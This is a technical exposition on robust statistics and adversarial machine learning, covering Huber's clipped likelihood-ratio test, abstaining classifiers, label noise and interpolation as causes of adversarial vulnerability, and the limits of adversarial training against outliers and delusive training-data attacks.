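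*A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971), which also introduced the breakdown point, had already covered both kinds of error in a single definition. It measures changes to a distribution by the Prokhorov distance, the smallest number π for which one can pair clean and corrupted observations so that at most a fraction π of the pairs differ by more than π. An adversary can therefore replace a few points arbitrarily and move all the others slightly while keeping this distance small.

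The ten thermometer readings show the difference from the other distances. The logger fault, which turned one reading in ten into 1020.9, has a Prokhorov distance of 0.1 because a tenth of the readings moved a long way. The miscalibration also has a Prokhorov distance of 0.1, because every reading moved by 0.1 degrees. Total variation, by contrast, rated the miscalibration as far worse, and Wasserstein-1 the logger fault. (Using one number for a share and a length has a cost. In Fahrenheit, the miscalibration would be 0.18 and the logger fault still 0.1.)

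In Hampel's definition, an estimator is robust if a small change in the data, measured by Prokhorov distance, causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate, however large the sample. Such a change can shift every point slightly and move a small share of points arbitrarily far. The mean is not robust in this sense, because even a tiny share of distant points can change it greatly, but the median of normal data is. Classical robust statistics therefore dealt with small perturbations as well as outliers, before machine learning did.

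### Outliers and small errors together

In one dimension, the two kinds of error roughly add up. Suppose a thermometer reads 0.1 too high and 1% of the readings are 1,000, while the true values come from N(0, 1). In a large sample, the mean is 10.1 and the median is 0.11. Nearly all of the median's error comes from the miscalibration, which no estimator can remove.

In many dimensions, it was unclear whether a fast algorithm could cope with both. Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, study an adversary who acts in two steps. He moves all n points, subject to the condition that for every unit vector v,

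(1/n) Σ |v · (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)| ≤ r.

The adversary then replaces εn of the moved points with anything he likes. The condition limits the average movement in each direction separately, which is much weaker than limiting the average distance moved. For example, if every point in 10,000 dimensions gets independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate, each point moves about 10 units, but the average movement in any one direction is only about 0.08 (given enough points).

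Small movements alone would be easy to handle because the sample mean would again be off by at most r. Filtering could handle outliers if no other points were moved. The combination is a problem because filtering relies on a variance check, and an adversary whose average movement is limited can still inflate the variance without adding any outliers of the usual kind. With 10,000 points and r = 0.1, the adversary can move one point 500 units in some direction and another 500 units the opposite way. The average movement is 0.1, but the variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 51.

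Pittas and Pensia treat the few points that moved far as outliers too. If the average movement in a direction is r, at most a share ε of the points can have moved by more than r/ε. Among the rest, the average squared movement is at most of order (r/ε) · r = r²/ε, which is small enough for the stability condition. The points to set aside may differ from one direction to the next, but the proof needs one set that works for all directions. They obtain it from a minimax theorem, which lets them swap the order in which the set and the direction are chosen.

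It follows that any algorithm that relies only on stability, including the filter, still works. The user only has to change one setting, by replacing δ with a constant multiple of δ + r. When ε is below some small constant, the error in a large sample is of order

- ε√log(1/ε) + r, if the clean data have variance 1 in every direction and tails no heavier than normal
- √ε + r, if the variance in every direction is at most 1.

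Both rates are the best possible under those assumptions. Pittas and Pensia credit Zhu, Jiao and Tse with the first study of the combined problem, and Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee with the first efficient algorithm for it, under the stricter limit on average distance. Existing fast algorithms achieve the first rate, although Nietert and colleagues had suspected that none could. This is reassuring, since someone with a real data set rarely knows which kind of corruption it contains.

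### Huber's 1965 test

The remaining cell, in which an adversary replaces some of the test data, also has a classical solution. A hypothesis test can act as a classifier for whole batches. It takes a batch of observations and decides whether they came from P₀ or from P₁, two distributions that the statistician has fixed in advance. Nothing is left to fit when the batch arrives, so an adversary who corrupts part of it is attacking at test time. (A statistician might still call the batch a sample, which is one more reason to ask what the data are for.)

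The classical test multiplies the likelihood ratios p₁(xⱼ)/p₀(xⱼ) of all the observations and chooses P₁ if the product is large. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, pointed out that a single factor close to zero or infinity can change the result. He therefore clipped each factor, replacing values below a constant c′ with c′ and values above a constant c″ with c″.

Let P₀ be N(0, 1) and P₁ be N(1, 1), so that each factor is e^(x − 0.5). Suppose nine observations are 0 and the tenth is 30. Each zero contributes a factor of about 0.61, and together they contribute 0.011, which favours P₀. The tenth observation contributes 6.5 trillion, so the product is about 70 billion and the classical test chooses P₁. For ε = 0.1, the right constants are c′ = 0.54 and c″ = 1.87. With these, the tenth observation contributes only 1.87, the product is 0.02, and the test chooses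 P₀. An adversary who replaces one observation can multiply the product by at most 1.87/0.54, or about 3.5.

The constants come from the same kind of argument as Huber's location estimator. Of all the ways to contaminate P₀ and P₁ by 10% each, one gives the pair of distributions that is hardest to tell apart. The ordinary likelihood ratio for that pair is exactly the clipped ratio for P₀ and P₁. The logarithm of each factor, x − 0.5 capped at ±0.62, has the same shape as the ψ function of the location estimator.

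The clipped test has the highest guaranteed probability of detecting the alternative over all distributions near P₁, among all tests that keep the probability of wrongly rejecting P₀ below a set level for every distribution near P₀ (*Robust inference*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) extends the idea to data that arrive one observation at a time.

### Abstaining on arbitrary test points

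Clipping works because the adversary controls only part of the batch and the honest observations outweigh his. It doesn't help when each test point needs its own label. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) address that problem and let the adversary choose any test points. They cite a study of spammers who get explicit images past detectors with conspicuous changes, such as a large coloured rectangle, that fall outside any small perturbation radius.

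Without further help, the learner's task is impossible. A test point may be so far from the training data that nothing indicates its label. Or the adversary may find a single point that the classifier gets wrong and submit it over and over, so that the error rate approaches 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give the learner two advantages: he may abstain, and he sees the unlabelled test points before deciding where to abstain. The game runs as follows:

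1. The learner fits a classifier h to n labelled examples from the clean distribution P.
2. The adversary, who knows h, the true labelling rule and the training data, chooses n test points.
3. The learner looks at the test points without their labels and picks a region S. He classifies the points in S with h and abstains on the rest.

Abstaining on everything would avoid all errors, so the guarantee also limits how often the learner abstains on fresh examples from P.

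Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts with S as the whole space. It searches for a classifier c, from the same class as h, that agrees with h on almost all the training points in S but disagrees with h on many of the test points in S. If it finds one, it removes from S every point where c and h disagree, then searches again. It stops when no such c is left.

This works because the true labelling rule is one of the candidates for c. It agrees with h on the training data, so if h made many errors on the test points in S, the true rule would disagree with h there and the search would continue. For example, suppose an attacker submits the same doctored stop sign 1,000 times in a batch of 10,000 pictures. If the learner had fixed its rule for abstaining in advance, that rule might accept all the copies. Rejectron can find a classifier that fits the training photographs equally well but labels the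 1,000 copies differently, and abstain on them.

Ignoring logarithms, the share of test points that h gets wrong is of order √(V/n), and so is the share of clean examples on which the learner abstains. Here V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. The square root comes from a trade-off between errors and wrongful abstentions. If each round removes at least a share t of the test points, there are at most 1/t rounds, and each may wrongly remove a share of about V/n of the clean distribution. The errors are then about t and the wrongful abstentions about V/(nt), and these are equal when t = √(V/n). For intervals on a line, V is 2, so with 10,000 examples the rate is about 0.014, compared with 0.0002 when test and training data come from the same distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the square root in general.

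The guarantee doesn't limit abstentions on the test points directly. If the test points come from a distribution Q,

abstention rate on Q ≤ abstention rate on P + TV(P, Q).

When the adversary replaces 10% of the test distribution, the learner abstains at most about 10 percentage points more often than on clean data. When the adversary moves every test point slightly, the total variation distance between the clean and altered distributions can be 1, and the bound then no longer limits how often the learner abstains. The learner may make few errors only because it rarely answers. So a guarantee for replaced test points is of limited use against adversarial examples, even though both attacks happen after training.

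In a small experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. In another, they repeated a classifier's mistakes many times in the test set. A variant of the algorithm that ignores the training labels kept its accuracy high and abstained mostly on the capitals and the repeated mistakes. The method needs a batch of test data, which an autonomous car doesn't have when it sees a sign. An operator could still run it every evening to find suspicious groups of pictures. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method where most of the abstentions would fall on one group of people, as with a classifier trained mainly on light-skinned faces.

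Rejectron also assumes that some classifier in the class labels everything correctly, in training and at test time. If the best one is wrong on a share η of each, no method can guarantee that errors and abstentions stay below order √η, so when η is 1%, they may reach about 10%. Rejectron's subroutine for finding the best-fitting classifier in the class can also be slow in many dimensions. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete algorithms for this setting whose running time stays manageable as the dimension grows, for classes such as linear classifiers. Noise in the training data still weakens the guarantees. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), the bound on test errors includes the training errors of the fitted classifier and of a reference classifier, multiplied by a factor R greater than 1.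 If R is 10 and those training errors add up to 1%, they add ten percentage points to the bound.

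## Does a model fitted robustly to contaminated data resist perturbed inputs?

A model fitted robustly to contaminated data does not generally resist perturbed inputs, because it shares the weaknesses of a model fitted to clean data. The one link between the two problems is that wrong training labels can create adversarial examples if the model fits them.

### One strong feature and 400 weak ones

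Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input with label y comes from N(yμ, I). The vector μ has 401 coordinates, of which one is 2 and the other 400 are 0.1. A linear classifier's margin y(w·x) is then normal with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. As before, the prediction survives every perturbation of at most r in the maximum norm if the margin exceeds r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so

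robust accuracy = Φ((w·μ − r‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂).

No classifier, linear or not, is more accurate on clean inputs than w = μ. Here w·μ = 4 + 4 = 8, ‖w‖₂ = 2.83 and ‖w‖₁ = 42. At r = 0.3 the formula gives an accuracy of Φ((8 − 12.6)/2.83) = Φ(−1.63), or about 5%.

| Classifier | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates, w = μ | 99.8% | 91.0% | 44.4% | 5.2% |
| Strong coordinate only | 97.7% | 97.1% | 96.4% | 95.5% |
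| The 400 weak coordinates only | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.3% | 0.003% |

On clean data, the weak coordinates together are exactly as informative as the strong one. But the adversary can change every coordinate by 0.3. This shifts each weak coordinate's average from 0.1 to −0.2, so the weak coordinates now favor the wrong label, while the strong coordinate's average only falls from 2 to 1.7. At r = 0.3, putting any weight on a weak coordinate does more harm than good, so the best linear classifier uses only the strong coordinate.

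Suppose an adversary contaminates the training data. The statistician can multiply each input by its label, which turns the clean points into draws from N(μ, I), and then apply a robust mean estimator such as the filter. If the estimator works perfectly, it returns μ, and she gets the classifier with 5% robust accuracy. No estimate within 0.1 of μ gives a robust accuracy above 8%. The vector that keeps only the strong coordinate is 2 units from μ, and a contamination guarantee is meant to prevent errors that large.

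Contamination can even make the classifier more robust to perturbations. Suppose 5% of the points, after multiplication by their labels, have 2 in the strong coordinate and −1.9 in each weak one. In a large sample, the ordinary mean of each weak coordinate is then 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1.9 = 0. A classifier based on the ordinary mean therefore gives the weak coordinates no weight, and its robust accuracy is 95.5%. The filter would detect a variance of about 77 along the weak coordinates, remove the planted points and recover μ, so robust accuracy would fall to about 5%. No attacker would want to plant these points, but they show that the filter can meet its guarantee and still make the classifier less robust to perturbations.

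The example depends on the norm. A change of 0.3 in all 401 coordinates has a Euclidean length of 6. If the adversary were instead limited to changes of Euclidean length 0.3, w = μ would still be the best choice, with a robust accuracy of 99.4%.

### The models behind the example

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved a similar result for all classifiers, not just linear ones. In their model, the strong feature equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is normal with variance 1 and mean ay, where a is small. If the adversary can change each feature by as much as 2a, then any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p).

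When p = 0.95, the strong feature is wrong and contradicts the weak ones in 5% of clean inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs on 1% of all inputs, so it gets at most a fifth of these wrong and must usually predict the label that the weak features indicate. An adversary can shift the weak features of the other 95% by 2a, which makes those inputs look exactly like the misleading ones. The classifier then usually follows the weak features, which now indicate the wrong label, so it is right on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs.

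This argument does not depend on the training sample. Tsipras and colleagues also show that a support vector machine, a standard linear method, fitted to unlimited clean data has ordinary accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1% if a is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Even a perfect robust estimator would therefore return a classifier that fails more than 99% of the time under attack.

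Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied two normal distributions with means μ and −μ and a general covariance matrix Σ, against an adversary that can move each input up to a fixed Euclidean distance. The classifier predicts sign(x·Σ⁻¹μ). They compared ordinary maximum likelihood with a version that maximizes the likelihood of the worst perturbed inputs. When the distance is small, both versions learn the same mean and differ only in the covariance matrix. The robust version treats low-variance directions as if they had more variance, and so relies on them less. For example, a coordinate with mean 0.3 and variance 0.01 gets a weight of 30 in ordinary fitting, but would get only 0.3 if the variance were 1. A better estimate of the mean therefore can't provide the robustness in this model, because the robust classifier already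 uses the true mean.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* looked for weak features in real images. The researchers changed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network would classify it as a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, nearly all the new labels look wrong. Yet a network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When the new label depended on the old one, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class, accuracy was still 43.7%. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs. These patterns belong to the clean distribution, so an estimator meant to fit that distribution would be wrong to discard them as contamination.

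### Objections to these models

Later work has qualified both accounts. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, object that the model of Tsipras and colleagues allows no classifier to be both accurate and robust, although people seem to be both when they classify photographs. They cite Yang and colleagues, who found that the classes in image data sets are well separated. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, make the same objection.

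Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge two other limits in footnotes. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use predictive features, so such features can't be the only cause of adversarial examples. Gabriel Goh found that a little of the accuracy on the randomly relabelled data can come from robust features that leaked into it. There are also rival explanations, such as superposition (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, 2025).

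The separation objection is strong against the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict. It is weaker against the argument about contamination, which needs only that ordinary fitting on clean data gives a vulnerable classifier. Ilyas and colleagues describe a data set on which some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but standard losses still lead to a vulnerable one. A robust estimator of the standard solution would be vulnerable there too.

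### When a model fits its wrong labels

In the Gaussian example, all the damage comes from the clean distribution. Bad data can cause the same kind of damage if the model interpolates, meaning it fits every training point exactly. Large neural networks often interpolate, even with wrong labels, and can remain accurate on new clean inputs, which is called benign overfitting.

Suppose the 100,000 road-sign photographs fall into 100 groups of equal size. Each group contains one kind of sign and fits in a ball of radius r/2, so any two photographs in it are at most r apart. Someone mislabels each photograph with probability ε = 0.01. A group then contains ten mislabelled photographs on average, and the chance that it contains none is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%. The probability that every group contains at least one mislabelled photograph is therefore above 99%.

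A model that interpolates returns the wrong label at each mislabelled photograph. Every new picture from a group is within r of a mislabelled photograph, so an adversary can make the model fail on every picture by changing it into that photograph. The model's ordinary accuracy could still be 100%, because it might be wrong only at those 1,000 or so exact points.

Sanyal and colleagues proved the general version. Suppose N balls of radius r/2 together contain at least a share c₁ of the distribution, each holds at least c₂/N of it, and no ball contains more than one class. If the number of training examples is at least

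n = (N/(εc₂)) · log(N/δ),

then with probability 1 − δ every classifier that fits all the noisy labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ at radius r. For the road signs, with c₁ = c₂ = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 92,000 photographs. The theorem holds for any kind of model, but real photographs are unlikely to form such tidy groups.

Their experiments began with a case close to the theorem. They took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 from MNIST, made 4,000 noisy copies, flipped some of the labels and trained a network until it made no training errors. With very little noise, the copies were so similar that the network couldn't fit the wrong labels, and both its ordinary and its adversarial error stayed low. With more noise it could fit them, and at a noise variance of 1, ordinary test error stayed near zero over a range of label error rates while adversarial error jumped.

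In a projection of the network's internal representations, most of the adversarial examples also lay close to mislabelled training points of the opposite class, as the theorem would suggest. On the full MNIST data, random labels again raised adversarial error much faster than ordinary error.

### A lower bound with fewer assumptions

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the requirements that each ball hold a minimum share of the data and only one class. Take any bounded region C, and let N be the number of balls of radius r/2 needed to cover it. If

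n ≥ (8N/(P(C)ε)) · log(2N/δ),

then with probability 1 − δ every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least P(C)/4, where P(C) is the share of the distribution inside C. With N = 100, P(C) = 1 and the same ε and δ as before, about 790,000 examples guarantee a risk of at least 25%. This is weaker than the result for the tidy groups, but it applies to every distribution on a bounded region.

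But for images, N is enormous. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples to apply to MNIST at r = 0.2, while the experiments showed the effect with 50,000. Covering the pixel space with cubes of side 0.2 takes about 10⁵⁴⁸ cubes, which is still far too many. They also calculate that for the theorem to explain the results on CIFAR-10, the images would have to lie in a space of fewer than two dimensions.

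A better proof can't close this gap, because there is a distribution on a sphere in d dimensions for which some classifier fits 1.01ᵈ noisy examples and still has an adversarial risk that vanishes as d grows. The training points are so far apart that hardly any new input lies near a mislabelled one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, for which 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion.

The way networks fit wrong labels probably explains this. A classifier could confine each error to a tiny region around the mislabelled point, but a trained network may misclassify a much larger one. Paleka and Sanyal give an example in which the data lie on a line in the plane and each mislabelled point produces a T-shaped region of error, with its foot on the point and its wide top just above the line. Correctly labelled points under the top are classified correctly, but a small upward perturbation moves them into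 the region of error. About 1/ε training examples are then enough for a substantial adversarial risk, whereas a classifier with tiny error regions would have a risk of order r on the same data. Paleka and Sanyal only conjecture that simple neural networks behave similarly.

### Random, human and malicious errors

Random label errors are nearly as harmful as chosen ones. Paleka and Sanyal compare an attacker who picks which points to mislabel with a process that flips labels at random. The random flips cause at least half the attacker's adversarial risk when the perturbation radius is doubled and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. The attacker's only advantage is being able to spread the wrong labels evenly, and enough random errors will cover the same regions.

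Human labelling mistakes seem to do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit CIFAR-10 labels chosen by a majority vote of three annotators. About 9% of these labels were wrong. The resulting networks were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels, while random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. People tend to mislabel unusual pictures, and few test images lie near those. Two data sets with the same ε can therefore produce models with very different adversarial risks.

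### Ordinary noise

Interpolation can cause harm even when nobody has corrupted anything. In regression, the measured outcomes usually contain some random error, and a curve that passes through all of them has to bend sharply. Hao and Zhang studied linear regression with more parameters than observations, where many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, and took the shortest one. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, its ordinary risk R goes to zero as the sample grows. With a Euclidean radius r, its adversarial risk is at least

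r² · E‖θ̂‖² + R,

where θ̂ is the fitted coefficient vector. Fitting the noise makes θ̂ longer and longer, so the adversarial risk goes to infinity even though the true coefficients have a fixed length. Without noise, the fit is a projection of the true vector and can't be longer than it. The problem is therefore the fitted noise, not the number of parameters. Ridge regression, which penalizes long vectors, doesn't remove the conflict: under a further condition on the data, no penalty makes both risks small.

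Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, extended the result to every method that comes close to all the noisy observations. An adversary who can move an input by r can reach any training point within r of it and choose the one with the largest error. More data give the adversary more points to choose from, so a larger sample can make an interpolating method less robust. In one simulation, they estimated the curve x³ − x from 80 noisy observations. The table gives the median squared error over 100 runs.

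| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, which smooths over the noise | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, but altered at the 80 training inputs to come within 0.3 of each observation | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial that passes through every observation | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Neural network with the smallest weights that fit every observation | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The network's errors varied a lot between runs, but the second row is convincing by itself. Changing the curve at 80 isolated points tripled the error under attack without changing the ordinary error.

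Peng and Yang conclude that neural networks that interpolate their training data cannot be robust. That seems too strong for images. Their theorem assumes that inputs are spread fairly evenly over a cube. If 50,000 training images were spread evenly, the expected number within 0.3 of a new 784-pixel image, in the maximum norm, would be below 10⁻¹⁶⁰, so interpolation would add negligible risk. Some results for classification are also favourable. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit and still have nearly the lowest possible ordinary and adversarial risk, if the perturbations are moderate.

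### How much does it help to resist bad labels?

Robust fitting can help a good deal when a model is vulnerable to perturbed inputs because it has fitted label errors. In the road-sign example, a procedure that ignored the mislabelled photographs should not create the pockets around them. Stopping training early can have a similar effect. In the experiment with noisy copies of two digits, Sanyal and colleagues found that after 20 iterations the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, and it had far fewer adversarial examples than after 160.

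But they also state that removing wrong labels is not enough, because networks tend to learn simpler boundaries than robustness requires. On CIFAR-100, which has both broad and narrow classes, they trained one network on the broad labels and another on the narrow ones, then combined the second network's outputs into the broad classes. The network trained on narrow labels had a lower adversarial error at every radius they tested. They added no label noise for either network, so the difference must come from how narrow the labels were.

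In *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), three image classifiers relied more on non-robust features as the labels on their Caltech101 training photographs became noisier. Label noise may therefore do harm even at inputs that are not close to a mislabelled point.

It's less clear whether to also remove difficult examples with correct labels. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that memorizing mislabelled examples hurts robustness, while memorizing harmless unusual ones improves ordinary accuracy and has little effect on robustness. But *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that when adversarial training included a larger share of hard examples, robust accuracy fell and ordinary accuracy rose. A filter that discards high-loss points could therefore raise robust accuracy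 partly by discarding good data, which would lower ordinary accuracy.

Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, propose a single training loss from robust statistics to counter both label noise and adversarial attacks. The loss gives less weight to training examples whose labels the model assigns low probability. They report better results under both kinds of corruption on three image data sets. But their robustness theorems cover random label errors and an infinitesimal share of contaminated inputs, and don't bound the effect of an adversary moving a test input by r.

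With unlimited clean data, the method also provably recovers the true class probabilities, if the model can represent them. This is normally desirable, but in the Gaussian example the true probabilities lead to the classifier w = μ, which has a robust accuracy of 5% at r = 0.3.

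## Does adversarial training protect against corrupted training data?

Adversarial training gives no general protection against outliers in the training data. In linear regression, a single bad point can still move the fitted model anywhere. The failure is clearest there because the worst-case loss has a simple formula. Adversarial training helps when an attacker has changed the training inputs slightly and left the labels alone, since it prepares a model for that kind of change.

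### The worst squared loss in linear regression

Suppose a model predicts y by x·β, where β is a vector of coefficients, and an adversary may add δ to x with no coordinate of δ larger than r. The error becomes

y − (x + δ)·β = (y − x·β) − δ·β.

As with linear classifiers, δ·β can take any value between −r‖β‖₁ and r‖β‖₁, where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The adversary picks the sign that pushes the error further from zero, so the worst squared loss is

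(|y − x·β| + r‖β‖₁)².

Adversarial training minimizes the average of this worst-case loss over the sample. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) give the same formula for any norm in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, with the dual norm of β in place of ‖β‖₁.

If e is the ordinary error y − x·β, the square expands to e² + 2r‖β‖₁|e| + r²‖β‖₁². The last two terms penalize large coefficients, much as ridge regression and the lasso do, but this penalty doesn't stop a corrupted point from distorting the coefficients.

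### One corrupted point in ten

If ten observations with a single input all equal (1, 1), adversarial training minimizes |1 − β| + r|β|. For β between 0 and 1, this equals 1 − (1 − r)β, which falls as β grows if r is below 1. For β above 1, it rises. The fit is therefore β = 1 for every r below 1, the same as without an adversary.

Now someone replaces one of the ten points with (K, −cK). The sum of the worst-case losses is

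9(|1 − β| + r|β|)² + (K|β + c| + r|β|)².

At β = −c, the sum is 9(|1 + c| + r|c|)² + r²c², which does not depend on K. At any β that differs from −c by at least t > 0, the sum is at least K²t², which exceeds the sum at −c once K is large enough. The fit therefore tends to −c as K grows, and the adversary can choose any c. For c = 1, the fitted slopes are as follows.

| K | Ordinary least squares | Adversarial training, r = 0.1 | Adversarial training, r = 0.5 |
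|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.83 | −0.82 | −0.74 |
| 100 | −0.998 | −0.999 | −1 |

At K = 100, adversarial training does slightly worse than ordinary least squares. Its loss has a corner at β = −c, and its fit reaches exactly −1 at K = 208 for r = 0.1 and at K = 68 for r = 0.5. The least squares fit only approaches −1.

No fixed radius r is large enough to prevent this. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, with one input, the fit is zero exactly when r is at least |Σxᵢyᵢ|/Σ|yᵢ|. In the corrupted sample this threshold grows roughly in proportion to K, so the adversary can always push it above r by choosing a large enough K.

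A wrong outcome can also do unlimited damage when the input is normal. If the corrupted point is (1, −1000), the slope is −99 under least squares and −76 under adversarial training with r = 0.1. The penalty reduces the harm by about a quarter, but a large enough error in the outcome can still make the slope arbitrarily steep.

When a linear model has more coefficients than observations, it can even reproduce every wrong outcome in its training data despite adversarial training. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if some β fits the data exactly, adversarial training with any radius up to a certain threshold returns the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. Ridge regression and the lasso return an exact fit only in the limit as their penalties go to zero.

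### What the lasso results cover

The lasso minimizes the squared error plus a multiple of ‖β‖₁, and it tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved that it solves a robust regression problem, which seems to conflict with the example above. Put the inputs in a matrix X with one row per observation and one column per feature, and let the adversary add a matrix Δ whose column j has a Euclidean length of at most bⱼ. Then, for every β,

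max over Δ of ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂ = ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + Σ bⱼ|βⱼ|.

With equal bounds and normalized columns, minimizing the right-hand side gives the lasso, except that the error term is not squared. This changes only which penalty weight corresponds to which bound. (*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states the equivalence for orthonormal features, but the proof by Xu and colleagues does not need that condition.)

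The bound on each column limits how much this adversary can change a feature across the whole sample. With 100 observations and a bound of 1, he can change every value of the feature by 0.1 or a single value by 1. Adversarial training instead limits the change to each row. Ribeiro and colleagues show that the row limit gives adversarial training, while the column limit gives the square-root lasso, the version with the unsquared error.

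Neither budget is large enough to create a distant outlier, since moving an input from 1 to K takes a change of K − 1. *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* (Alfons, Croux and Gelper, 2013) proves that the lasso has a breakdown point of 1/n, the lowest possible value, using outliers of the same form as (K, −cK). The lasso is therefore robust to small changes in its features but not to a single arbitrary data point.

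Their theorem doesn't directly apply to adversarial training, though. It covers estimators that minimize a loss plus a separate penalty, whereas the term 2r‖β‖₁|e| multiplies the penalty ‖β‖₁ by the error. Ribeiro and colleagues found that adversarial training still coincides with the lasso when every feature has mean zero, all outcomes are positive, and the coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds its outcome. All the errors are then positive and their average equals the average outcome, so the term averages to a constant times ‖β‖₁. On data from 442 diabetes patients, the two methods gave nearly identical sets of coefficients.

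A sample that contains the point (K, −cK) with a positive c has a negative outcome, so it violates these conditions. But the argument from the ten-point example doesn't depend on them. It holds for any number of features if the outlier has K in one feature and 0 in the rest. Adversarially trained regression therefore also has a breakdown point of 1/n.

If absolute error replaces squared error, the mixed term disappears and the average worst-case loss is the average of |e| plus r‖β‖₁. This is one of the cases in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014). The theorem of Alfons and colleagues applies to it exactly, so the breakdown point is again 1/n. Minimizing absolute error over a list of numbers gives the median, which resists outliers, but in regression a point with a very large input has so much leverage that it can still determine the slope.

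Alfons and colleagues instead fit the lasso only to the h observations with the smallest errors, which raises the breakdown point to (n − h + 1)/n. With ten observations and h = 7, it takes four bad points to break the estimate. Changing the loss can also help in practice. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) fitted linear regressions to 1,000 points with up to 90% outliers. Stochastic gradient descent did not converge on the squared error, but it converged better with two adaptive losses that limit the influence of outliers.

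### Small changes to every training input

Adversarial training is much more useful against an attacker who moves each training input by at most r and keeps its correct label. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) calls this a delusive attack, which is meant to make the trained model inaccurate on unaltered test inputs. Removing mislabelled examples does not help, because every label is correct.

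They proved that for any model θ, the ordinary risk on the clean distribution is at most the robust risk at radius r on the perturbed one. The proof is short. If the attacker moved x to x̂, then x lies in the ball of radius r around x̂. The worst point in that ball is at least as bad as x, so

ℓ(θ, (x, y)) ≤ max over ‖x′ − x̂‖ ≤ r of ℓ(θ, (x′, y)).

Averaging both sides gives the theorem. Adversarial training minimizes the right-hand side, which is an upper bound on the loss on the clean inputs, and doing so doesn't require access to those inputs.

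For example, suppose an attacker moves all ten points from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1). Adversarial training with r = 0.1 returns a slope of 0.909. With this slope, the squared loss on the clean points is (1 − 0.909)² = 0.0083, and the worst-case loss on the moved points is (0.1 × 0.909)² = 0.0083, so the bound holds with equality.

This argument does not apply to the outlier (K, −cK) because the attacker changed its outcome and moved its input by K − 1. The ball of radius r around the corrupted point does not contain the clean point, so a low worst-case loss in that ball does not guarantee a low loss on clean data. The theorem and the breakdown result therefore don't conflict.

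In the 401-coordinate example, an attacker who shifts every training coordinate by 0.3 towards the wrong label lowers the strong coordinate's mean from 2 to 1.7 and each weak coordinate's mean from 0.1 to −0.2. Ordinary fitting then gives the weak coordinates negative weights, and the resulting classifier is about 14% accurate on clean inputs. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.3 again produces a classifier that uses only the strong coordinate, and it is 97.7% accurate on clean inputs.

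Tao and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm radius of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images for three of the six attacks.

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Towards a different class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Towards the correct class | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
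| Same random pattern for all images of a class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

The attacker in the last row doesn't need a model. He draws one faint random pattern for each class and adds it to every image of that class. An ordinary network appears to learn the patterns and ignore the objects, so it does no better than guessing on test images without patterns. On a two-class subset of ImageNet with a radius of 0.1, the six attacks reduced the accuracy of ordinary training from 96% to between 48% and 84%, while adversarial training reached between 84% and 93%.

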